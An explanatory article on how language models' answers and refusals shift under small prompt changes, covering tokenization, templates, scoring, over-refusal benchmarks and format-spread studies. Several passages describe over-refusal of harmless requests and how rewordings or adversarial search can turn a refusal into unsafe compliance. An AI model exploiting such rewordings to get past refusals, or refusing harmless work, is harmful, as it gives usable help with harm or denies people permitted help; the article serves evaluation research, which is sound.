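# Measuring how sharply language models change their behaviour when a prompt is slightly altered

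## How a prompt becomes a score or a refusal

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to respond differently when someone changes the prompt (the text given to the model) in a way that should make no difference. The change may be an extra space, a dash in place of a colon, or a rewording of the request. Researchers call a small change a perturbation when they intend it to preserve the meaning, though whether two prompts mean the same thing is sometimes debatable. After a perturbation, a model may give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly, or help with a request it had refused.

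This matters because people judge models by tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and developers quote benchmark scores when they compare models. A safety test is usually a set of harmful requests, and its result is the share that the model refuses. Each question or request, called an item, reaches the model in one wording that somebody chose. Wording here includes phrasing, layout and spelling.

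### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each of which has a number in a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. English text averages about four characters per token, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

A token can include a space. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) ran "Hello world!" through the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and got three tokens, numbered 9906, 1917 and 0. Number 1917 stands for "world" with a space in front of it. The same word without the space, or with a capital letter, can have a different number. A person reads all of these as the same word, but the model receives different numbers and has to learn from its training text that they are related.

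The model uses the tokens so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model therefore takes the tokens x₀ to xₙ₋₁ and returns P(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token. To write a reply, software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it picks a token that marks the end. Each pick becomes part of the input for the next one, so two replies that differ early on can become very different.

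An added space can therefore change the tokens, and with them the logits and probabilities. Whether the visible output changes depends partly on how close in probability the most likely next tokens were before the space was added.

### Templates and worked examples

A benchmark usually stores each item as just a question, perhaps some options, and the right answer. The tester inserts each item into a template, which is the fixed text and layout around it. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes a template as a series of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage" or "Answer", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a placeholder for the item's own text. The tester has to choose the descriptors, the separators, and what goes between fields, and there is no single correct choice for any of them.

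Many tests put a few solved examples before the item, which is called few-shot prompting (a prompt with no examples is zero-shot). The examples are more text for the model to continue and do not retrain it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* that testers include examples to supply knowledge of an unfamiliar task or to establish the style of answer they expect. The examples also give the tester another free choice, because a line break, a comma or a semicolon could separate one from the next.

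Sclar and colleagues build each prompt from an instruction, then the examples, then the item with its answer left blank. The same template formats the examples and the item, so with five examples, changing one separator in the template changes the prompt in six places.

Chat models use a template that wraps each message in markers for who is speaking and where the message starts and stops. These markers are also tokens, though users do not normally see them.

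### Temperature, and why two runs can differ

Software can pick the next token by always taking the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. As Real Python explains, the software divides the logits by the temperature before it applies softmax. If z stands for a logit and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

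$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the only two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap, giving 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 narrows the gap, giving 62% and 38%. As the temperature falls towards 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so software treats a setting of 0 as greedy decoding.

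Two runs of the same prompt can differ by design at any temperature above 0. At temperature 0 they should match, but often they don't. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The logits for one user's prompt therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is, and when two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post from LMSYS about a widely used program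 for running models, gives the same explanation.

Software can keep the order of additions fixed, which slows it somewhat, but a tester who reaches a commercial model over the internet usually cannot require this. Some current models also do not allow greedy decoding. Anthropic returns an error if a user sets Claude Opus 4.8's temperature to anything except the default, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature that model accepts.

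Any test of prompt sensitivity needs a noise floor, which is how much the outcomes change when the tester runs the identical prompt again. A flip is a change in the outcome on one item when only the wording changes. Some flips would have happened without the rewording, so only the excess over the noise floor is evidence of an effect from wording.

### Three ways of scoring an answer

Once a model has responded, testers need a way to decide whether the response is right. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that this is difficult because people can express one idea in many ways. The best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Testers have three common ways around this problem.

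They can avoid free text altogether and **compare the probabilities of the options**. The software shows the model a multiple-choice question, looks up the probability of each option as the continuation, and records the highest as the model's answer. If the options are single letters, this takes one look at the next-token probabilities. If an option runs to several tokens, the software adds up their log probabilities:

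$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is an option of m tokens. Each token adds a term that is zero or negative, so the total tends to favour short options. Some testers therefore divide the total by the option's length.

Even for a single-letter answer, the software has to look up one of several possible tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, where "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423. Published evaluations differ on which they use. The method also needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, and it is poorly suited to models that generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer.

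The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then **match the text**. In *Standard Scorers*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes several tools for this in its testing software, Inspect. One checks whether the reply ends with the expected answer. Another searches for a pattern, such as a letter after the word "ANSWER". If the pattern is missing, Inspect marks the reply incorrect, whatever else it says.

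Testers can also give the reply to a **judge model**, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge receives the question, the reply and a criterion for a correct answer, and returns a grade. It can accept a paraphrase that a pattern would miss. But a judge has its own prompt and temperature, and UK AISI's *Model Grading* warns that grades for borderline answers can change from run to run under default settings.

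The methods also treat failures differently. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts a reply in the wrong format as a wrong answer, but drops an item from the score if the judge returns no readable grade. Suppose a model gets 70 items right and 20 wrong, and 10 more are unreadable. The score is 70% (70 out of 100) if the model's replies are unreadable, but 78% (70 out of 90) if the judge's grades are. Researchers dispute how much of the sensitivity in the literature comes from scoring and how much from the models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) side with those who blame scoring.

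### Refusal, unsafe compliance and over-refusal

A safety test measures whether the model helps. A refusal is a response that declines the request. Unsafe compliance is a response that gives usable help with a harmful request. Some responses to harmful requests are neither, because the model does not decline but its answer is too vague or mistaken to be useful.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model refuses a harmless request. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test built to measure it, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Training that makes a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones that resemble them. A model that refused everything would get full marks on a safety test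 made up only of harmful requests, so careful testers also include harmless ones.

Refusals need scoring as well. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses text matching and counts a response as a refusal if it opens with a keyword from a fixed list. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) uses trained classifiers and counts a harmful prompt as accepted only when two of them agree. This rule can never count more acceptances than either classifier would alone. Some refusals don't come from the model itself. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* notes that separate cybersecurity classifiers can decline a request to Claude Opus 5. In that case, the test measures the classifiers and the model together.

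A model's refusal of a prompt, like any other output, has a probability. *Toxicity Detection for Free* estimates it by sampling 100 responses to one prompt and taking the fraction that are refusals. If a model refuses a harmful request 97% of the time, a tester who sends it once will most likely record a refusal, but a tester who samples 50 independent responses has a 78% chance of getting at least one that is not a refusal.

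### One item through two templates

An invented item shows where the recorded result can change. The question is which of four planets has the shortest day: A. Mars, B. Jupiter, C. Saturn or D. Earth. The answer is B, since Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours and Saturn takes a little over half an hour longer. The tester puts two worked examples before the item and tries two templates, which differ only in what follows the colon after the words "Question" and "Answer". The space template has a space there, and the line-break template has a line break.

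Switching the separator from a space to a line break changes the prompt's tokens in six places, because the two examples and the item itself each contain two separators. Some tokenizers fuse a colon and a line break into a single token, so the new prompt may not contain the old colon token. The expected answer token changes too. The space template ends at the colon, so the natural continuation is "B" with a space in front, while after a line break it is "B" alone. Scoring software that looks up the bare letter in both cases would compare four unlikely tokens under the space template, and their ranking might be a poor guide to the model's answer.

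Suppose the software looks up the right tokens and finds these probabilities, which are as invented as the item:

| Option | Space template | Line-break template |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mars | 6% | 6% |
| B. Jupiter (correct) | 46% | 40% |
| C. Saturn | 40% | 46% |
| D. Earth | 8% | 8% |

If the tester scores by comparing probabilities, a shift of six percentage points changes the item from correct under the space template to incorrect under the line-break template.

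If the model writes its answer at temperature 1, two runs of the space template will disagree, one right and one wrong, with probability 2 × 0.46 × 0.54, or about 50%. One run of each template will disagree with probability 0.46 × 0.60 + 0.54 × 0.40, or about 49%. A tester who runs each template once and sees a flip therefore learns almost nothing about the separator. Detecting the six-point difference would take many runs of each template.

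The form of the reply can also change. For example, the model might write "B" under the space template but "Jupiter has the shortest day" under the newline template. A program that searches for a letter would mark the second reply wrong, even though it is correct. A judge model would probably accept it. If the reply were "Jupiter, though Saturn is very close", the grade might depend on the judge's instructions or vary from run to run.

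A harmful request goes through the same steps. The near-tie may be between an opening that declines and one that starts to help, and the rest of the response tends to follow from whichever one the model produces.

This raises three questions. The first is what a benchmark score means if it depends on the template as well as the model. The second is whether anyone can certify a refusal, that is, prove that a model will refuse a harmful request in every wording within some stated distance of the original. A high average refusal rate offers little assurance, because an attacker needs only one wording that works. The third is whether developers can train models directly for steadiness without also teaching them to overlook small changes that do alter what a person is asking for.

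## When two prompts count as the same

A changed answer counts against a model only if the two prompts mean the same thing. If a rewording changes the right answer, the model should change its answer too. Researchers call a perturbation meaning-preserving when it should not change the right response, but they define "the same" differently.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, treat two prompts as equivalent if the expected answer stays the same, even if the tone changes. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, require the two versions to be true in exactly the same circumstances. A pair of prompts can meet the first definition but not the second. "They were afraid of the robots" and "They were not afraid of the robots" are true in opposite circumstances, but if the task is to list the people and places that a sentence names, both have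 the same right answer. Whether a change to a prompt preserves its meaning therefore depends partly on the task. Harmful requests have no answer key, so the nearest equivalent to having the same expected answer is that the model should refuse both wordings or neither.

### Kinds of perturbation

| Kind | Example | How safe is the assumption of equal meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A line break in place of a space | Very safe, except in code and other text where layout carries meaning |
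| Typing errors | "fantstic" for "fantastic" | Usually safe, unless the slip produces another word or alters a number |
| Synonyms | "crucial" for "imperative" | Fairly safe for everyday words, unsafe for technical terms |
| Sentence structure | Active voice to passive | Usually safe in everyday prose, less so in logic and mathematics |
| Irrelevant added text | A sentence about somebody else | Safe only if the addition has no bearing on the answer |
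| Translation | English to French and back | Uncertain, because languages divide up meanings differently |
| Tone or framing | "I urgently need to know", "Imagine that" | Often debatable |

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool with 68 perturbations. Tran used a judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, to label whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs meant the same. It labelled every pair that differed in formatting, in padding around the text or in conventions such as quotation marks as having the same meaning. For word-level changes, which include typing errors and synonyms, it did so for 74% of pairs. The share was low for text with an added persona or emotional opening, which Tran accepts as reasonable. Romanou and colleagues count the same kind of addition as meaning-preserving. For an exam question they are probably right, since the answer doesn't depend on how eager the person is. But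 someone who asks about a drug dose and mentions being a nurse may need a different reply from someone who doesn't.

Even a usually safe kind of automatic edit can change a prompt's meaning. For example, Romanou and colleagues keep the typing errors they introduce out of equations. They also delete stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". Some standard lists of stop words include "not", so a tester who uses one of those lists could reverse the meaning of a question.

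Replacing the words in a technical term with synonyms can change its meaning. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow shown by Kostić and colleagues, the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", which isn't the name of his theory or of anything else. They had told the model doing the rewriting to keep specialist terms. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for changes in sentence structure. Questions damaged in this way may account for some of that gap.

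Changes in structure are riskier in mathematics. In *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026), GPT-4o reworded true theorems, and human annotators checked 15 rewordings that altered a logical connective. Seven were wrong because they turned a one-way claim into a two-way one. If 3 divides two numbers, it also divides their sum, but the reverse is false because 3 divides 1 + 2 but divides neither 1 nor 2.

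Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested how added text affects open-weight models, including GPT-OSS 20B. A model had to choose "he" or "she" for a mechanic in a sentence that left the mechanic's gender open. The researchers then added a sentence in front whose pronoun revealed the gender of the customer. A reader learns nothing about the mechanic from this, yet the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the model's choice. In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, simple repetition of that pronoun could not explain the effect. It is unusually safe here to assume that the added text leaves the meaning of the original sentence unchanged. That assumption is weaker when a tester adds a stray fact to a real request, because people tend to assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason.

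Translators have to make choices that the original left open, such as whether "you" becomes the familiar "tu" or the formal "vous" in French. Dialects raise a similar problem. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) rewrote film reviews in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, in which "only" at the end of a sentence can just add emphasis. Claude 3.5 tended to read it as a limitation, and so as criticism.

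### Distance in characters and distance in meaning

Edit distance, the usual measure of how far apart two strings are, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It is a poor guide to meaning. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" takes nine edits but keeps the amount the same, while changing "$5" to "$6" takes one edit and changes the amount. Counting tokens has the same weakness, because an extra space and the word "not" may each add a single token.

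Some researchers build tests around this difference. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) makes the "5 dollars" kind of change to school mathematics problems, which should leave the answer the same. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) paraphrases each problem in one version and changes a single number in another. A model that works the problem out should keep its answer for the paraphrase and change it for the new number, while a model that has memorised the answer may give it both times.

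In Tran's data, the judge was somewhat less likely to rate larger edits as keeping the original meaning, but the correlation was weak (−0.37). Distance in meaning has no agreed unit. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses three levels, in which a rewrite keeps every entity, event and action in the original, drops one, or drops any number. This is easy to apply, but it gives every element equal weight. Replacing "a Python process" with "a person" after "kill" changes only one entity, but it turns a routine computing question into a request for help with murder.

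Adding a negation to a prompt is a small edit that often changes the right answer, but how often depends on the task. Otmakhova and colleagues added several kinds of negation, such as "not", "seldom" and "none", to test items and had people relabel them. The right answer changed for 53% of items on whether a review was positive, 49% on which person a pronoun referred to, and 41% on whether a speaker had contradicted the earlier conversation. A tester who assumed that negation always reverses the answer would have mislabelled about half the items.

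Hypothetical framings are harder to classify. "In my novel, a burglar picks this lock. How does she do it?" could be a disguised version of "How do I pick this lock?", or it could come from a novelist who needs a convincing scene but no working method, so the best replies to the two prompts may differ. If the model should withhold the method, though, it should do so in both cases, because a reader can use the instructions whatever story surrounds them. In that case, a model that refuses the direct question can still write a vague scene, but it makes a mistake if the scene includes the working method. For framings like this, testers need to check what the replies contain as well as count refusals.

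### Ways of checking equivalence

Formal rules give the strongest assurance that two prompts are equivalent, but they cover only a narrow range of changes. Sclar and colleagues generate their templates from a grammar that can vary only the layout. Thomas and Thomas base some of their rewordings on mathematical rules like the one that makes √x ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ √x equivalent. The guarantee no longer holds if the rewriting drops a condition. In some of Thomas and Thomas's items, GPT-4o left out what kind of number a theorem was about, which made a true statement false. Kostić and colleagues use grammatical rules to decide which changes a sentence allows, but a language model then makes the change and can get it wrong.

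Another method compares **embeddings**. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962 between their original items and the perturbed ones, excluding paraphrases. However, a score this high does not guarantee that two texts mean the same thing. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences that differ only in "may" and "may very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. When one of them was negated, the similarity rose to 0.98.

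Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that many embedding models are weak at recognising negation. For the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine models placed the negation closer to the original than a paraphrase, and the ninth placed both equally close. Over a larger set of close paraphrases, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time. Embeddings mostly capture a text's topic, which negation doesn't change.

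Human raters can spot a reversed meaning, but they are slow and do not always agree. Romanou and colleagues had three AI specialists rate GPT-4o's paraphrases from 1 to 5, with some deliberately bad ones mixed in, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Crowdworkers were harsher on the edits in FLUKE, accepting between 50% and 93% of them, depending on the kind of edit, as correctly made and still coherent. Otmakhova and colleagues then had people answer the edited items from scratch. This is probably the better check because it directly tests whether the correct answer has changed, but it needs experts when the items are hard.

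Judge models are cheaper, but they make mistakes that a person would notice. Tran's judge accepted "What is the capital of France" and a question beginning "Why did the capital of France" as the same, although the first asks for a name and the second for a reason. A judge may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the rewording. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the rewordings and to judge them, and its score matched the rounded average of the human ratings 83% of the time.

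Thomas and Thomas propose a check that requires no judgement of meaning. It flags a rewording if most models in a panel get the original item right and the rewording wrong. The check caught all seven of the faulty connectives. It also flagged 4 of 129 groups of items in MathCheck, a published benchmark, and removing those groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The check misses a faulty rewording if the right answer stays the same. It can also flag a sound rewording because many models share a weakness, and deleting such items would make the models look steadier than they are.

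### Excessive invariance

A model that answers "B" to every prompt never flips when the wording changes, and its spread, the gap between its best and worst scores across wordings, is zero. It is perfectly steady by these measures, but it is useless and would score 25% on a four-option test with evenly distributed answers. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly separates steadiness from accuracy by defining steadiness as giving the same answer to the same question, right or wrong.

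Excessive invariance means giving the same response to two prompts whose meanings differ in a way that matters, and the constant reply is its extreme case. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a real example, a model with an internal switch that marks a prompt as safe or unsafe. With the switch fixed at "unsafe", the model refused every prompt. When the model set the switch itself, it refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts in one test but answered only 32% of the safe ones.

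Milder forms appear when a prompt resembles something familiar. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) turns 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants with different answers, and finds that models often repeat the stock solution. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited 50 programming problems and ran the resulting programs against the original tests. When they swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", 54% of the programs from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the tests, while the rest still solved the old problem. They count each failure as adapting to the new problem, but the true rate of adaptation may be lower, since broken programs also fail. When they deleted most of the problem text but left a descriptive function name, about 85% of the programs still passed.

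Testers can detect excessive invariance with contrast pairs, which are prompts that look alike but call for different responses. *XSTest* (2023) is the best-known set for refusals. It has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as one about killing a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts made by minimally editing the safe ones, such as one about killing a person. A model that complies with everything gets full marks on the safe prompts and none on the unsafe ones.

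*PsychoSafe* (2026) shows why both the safe and the unsafe prompts in XSTest matter. The paper fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to refuse harmful requests in a more supportive way. The resulting model refused only 3.6% of the safe prompts, fewer than the original model did, but it also refused only 17% of the unsafe ones, down from 59%.

The same design works for questions of fact. Thomas and Thomas paired each true theorem with a false version made by one subtle edit, such as dropping a condition. A model that always answers "true" gets 50% when true and false theorems count equally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 93% and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 89%. The edits have to be subtle because models reject blunt negations more easily. Since the two prompts in a pair are so similar, a model that answers both correctly has to change its response sharply between them.

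### Ordinary and adversarial variation

Equivalent wordings can come from people who are not trying to change the model's behaviour, or from someone searching for a wording that will. Tran's tool marks which perturbations a real user could produce and excludes hidden instructions, which add a new request to the prompt. It also accepts letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, though few people type those by accident. In adversarial methods, the attacker tries many edits, or uses the model's internal calculations to choose them, and keeps the ones that change the behaviour.

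A claim about typical use, such as how much typing errors reduce a model's accuracy, needs a sample of ordinary variation. Ideally, the errors would be about as common in the sample as in real prompts. A wording that an attacker found after thousands of attempts is little evidence about typical use, because an ordinary user may never write it.

Sampling cannot establish that a model will refuse a harmful request in every nearby wording. That is a claim about the worst case, and establishing it takes an exhaustive check or a proof. A prompt of 100 characters has 9,400 variants with one character replaced, if each character can become any of 94 others, and about 44 million with two replaced. A tester who tried a thousand of the two-character variants at random and got a thousand refusals would have checked about one in 44,000. Deliberately searching for a wording that the model does not refuse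 is a harder test. Finding one disproves the claim, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was too weak.

Attackers also do not need to preserve meaning in the sense that benchmark designers care about. A prompt full of odd symbols works for them if the reply gives usable help. Equivalence checks that compare only the prompts can therefore exclude some of the most important attacks.

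## How far accuracy moves when only the format changes

Layout is a good place to start measuring sensitivity, because few people would argue that a dash in place of a colon changes what a question means. The usual measure is spread across a set of equivalent formats. If a(f) is a model's accuracy when every item in the test uses format f, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_i a(f_i) - \min_i a(f_i)$$

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues defined spread as the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across prompt formats. A model that scores 71%, 64% and 68% in three formats has a spread of 7 percentage points. Their program, FormatSpread, estimates spread without running every item in every format.

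### Generating equivalent formats

FormatSpread takes a task's original template and generates variants from a grammar, a set of rules for which strings may go where. The variants can differ in the casing of descriptors such as "Passage", the separator after each descriptor, and the string between fields, which may be a space, a line break or a comma. List labels can also change, for example from "(A)" to "II.". A template that reads "Passage: … Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE - … , ANSWER - …".

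Other rules keep the formats plausible. If two fields share a line, neither may have a line break after its descriptor. Separators that matched in the original template change together. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the program also edits the instruction to match. Even a template with two fields has hundreds of formats, because there are four casings and a dozen or more choices each for the separator and the space.

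### Searching for the best and worst formats

Running 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 model calls per task. To avoid most of these calls, FormatSpread treats the search as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler must choose which arm to pull next without knowing the payouts. Here each format is an arm, and each pull tests that format on a small batch of items not yet tried with it.

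The program uses Thompson sampling to choose which format to test next. For each format it keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each accuracy between 0 and 1 is given the results so far. Beta(α, β) has a mean of α/(α + β) and gets narrower as the two numbers grow. Every right answer adds 1 to α and every wrong answer adds 1 to β. In each round the program draws one random number from each format's curve and tests the format with the highest draw. This tends to be a format that has done well, but a format with few tests has a wide curve and sometimes gets the highest draw too, which keeps the program from dropping it too early.

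The program uses half of its budget to find the best format. It then keeps all its counts and uses the other half to find the worst, by testing the format with the lowest draw. Sclar and colleagues start every format with β = 5 and an α that makes the mean equal to the original format's accuracy, so if that accuracy is 50%, every format starts at Beta(5, 5). The table shows four rounds with three formats and batches of 20 items, using invented numbers.

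| Round | Draw for A | Draw for B | Draw for C | Format tested | Right answers | Updated curve | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.39 | B | 14 of 20 | Beta(19, 11) | 63% |
| 2 (best) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.52 | A | 8 of 20 | Beta(13, 17) | 43% |
| 3 (worst) | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.36 | C | 6 of 20 | Beta(11, 19) | 37% |
| 4 (worst) | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.41 | A | 9 of 20 | Beta(22, 28) | 44% |

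In round 2 the program tests A even though B has the higher mean, because A's curve is still wide and happened to produce a high draw. After four rounds B looks best and C worst, with about 27 points between their means. Eighty answers are far too few to trust that gap, and a real search uses tens of thousands.

With a total of 51,200 answers across 320 formats, Thompson sampling estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value, while dividing the answers equally, at 160 per format, came within 4 points. A simpler search that keeps making small improvements would probably do badly, because similar formats don't have similar accuracies. When Sclar and colleagues changed one part of a format and then another, accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about a third of cases, as would be expected by chance.

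### Results on models from 2022 and 2023

The main experiment used 53 tasks with short, fixed answers, such as sorting a passage by the kind of stereotype it contains. Sclar and colleagues randomly chose ten prompt formats for each task and tested versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 and of Falcon, another open model, with one or five worked examples. The median spread in accuracy across formats was 7.5 percentage points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

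A further search covered 320 formats on two models that were expensive to run. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. LLaMA-2-70B, with one worked example, had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 88. That maximum came from a task with two options, where guessing would get about half right. The model scored 92% in the best format and 4% in the worst. Using five examples instead of one did not help, and a quarter of the tasks still had spreads of 31 points or more.

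A format that works better on one model often does not work better on another. If one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This makes comparisons between models unreliable. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format with probability 0.141. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. A tester who used only one of the two formats would have had good statistical grounds for naming the wrong model as generally better, and testing more items in that format would not have revealed the problem.

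### Why the largest spread is a poor summary

Later papers often quote the 76-point spread, but it comes from one task out of 53 and is ten times the median. Each task's spread is the gap in accuracy between its best and worst formats, and 76 points is the largest of these gaps. Adding tasks can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a study that tests a wider range of tasks will tend to report a larger one even if its models are no more sensitive to format.

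Testing more formats can widen the measured spread between a task's best and worst accuracy, but can't narrow it. Ten formats therefore give only a lower bound on the spread across all the formats that the grammar allows. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from ten formats to twenty would increase the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

The spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats depends partly on how many formats a study tries. For LLaMA-2-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy across 500 formats was about 4 points on the median task. If accuracies were normally distributed with that standard deviation, the expected spread would be roughly 12 points with ten formats, 15 with twenty and 23 with 320, even though the model would be equally sensitive in each case. Spreads from two studies are comparable only if both tried about the same number of formats,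 of similar kinds.

Noise also raises the estimate. If a model's answer to each of 1,000 items were a coin toss, ten runs of the identical prompt would have an expected spread of about 5 points. Real models are steadier than that, but when Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, ran every prompt five times on four open models from 2024, 42% of the prompts produced more than one answer. The spread across ten formats is therefore a safe lower bound only if the spread from repeating one prompt is small by comparison.

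Mehta varied the format models had to answer in, for example plain text or JSON, a strict data format. Across five formats, the average spread in accuracy was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 for Phi-4, though most of the difference came from answers that the scoring program could not read.

### Changing a single separator

Su and colleagues made a much smaller change than FormatSpread does. They varied only the single character between worked examples in the prompt, trying a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. They ran five models from 2024 on the multiple-choice tests MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table gives the spreads in percentage points.

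| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less brittle, though Su and colleagues conclude that they are just as brittle as smaller ones. The 70B version of Llama had a narrower spread in accuracy than the 8B version on two tests and a wider one on the third. The test seems to matter at least as much as the model, since every open model's accuracy moved much less on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU.

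Many of these spreads depend on one or two characters. GPT-4o scored 33% on MMLU with a question mark between examples and 49% with a colon. Its scores with the other 28 characters lay between 61% and 79%, so leaving out those two would cut the spread from 45.6 points to 17.6. Gemma-2-9B's spread on CommonsenseQA would fall from 16.4 points to 2.4 without the question mark. Few people would choose a question mark to separate examples. The standard deviation across formats is more informative than the spread about how an ordinary choice of format changes a score, because a single bad format affects it less.

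Su and colleagues also write that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. In their MMLU scores, Llama-3.1-8B can lead only if the tester gives different models different separators. When the three small models share a separator, either Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B scores highest, whichever of the 30 characters is used.

The single character that separates examples in a prompt may matter so much partly because it affects how well the model finds the relevant example. In one experiment, the prompt listed pairs of keys and values, and the model had to return the value for a given key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Su and colleagues estimated each token's influence on the output by removing it, and found that the correct key had 25% more influence when the pairs were separated by line breaks than by spaces.

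Even a small model can be fairly insensitive to such changes. After Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary instructions, its MMLU score varied by only 1.2 points across the same 30 characters. The score varied by 2.2 points when they instead trained the model on randomly varied separators, which they had hoped would make it steadier.

### Larger and newer models

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared models directly and found much smaller spreads in the large ones. It tested ten formats from a grammar like FormatSpread's on ten of Sclar and colleagues' tasks. The average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The two large models' accuracy still moved by 8 to 10 points on some tasks. The paper does not report repeated runs of identical prompts, so some of GPT-4.1's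 3.2-point spread may be noise.

Models that read images can be similarly steady. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the option labels and the marks around them in questions about pictures. Gemma-3 scored between 76.6% and 78.1% across 16 such layouts.

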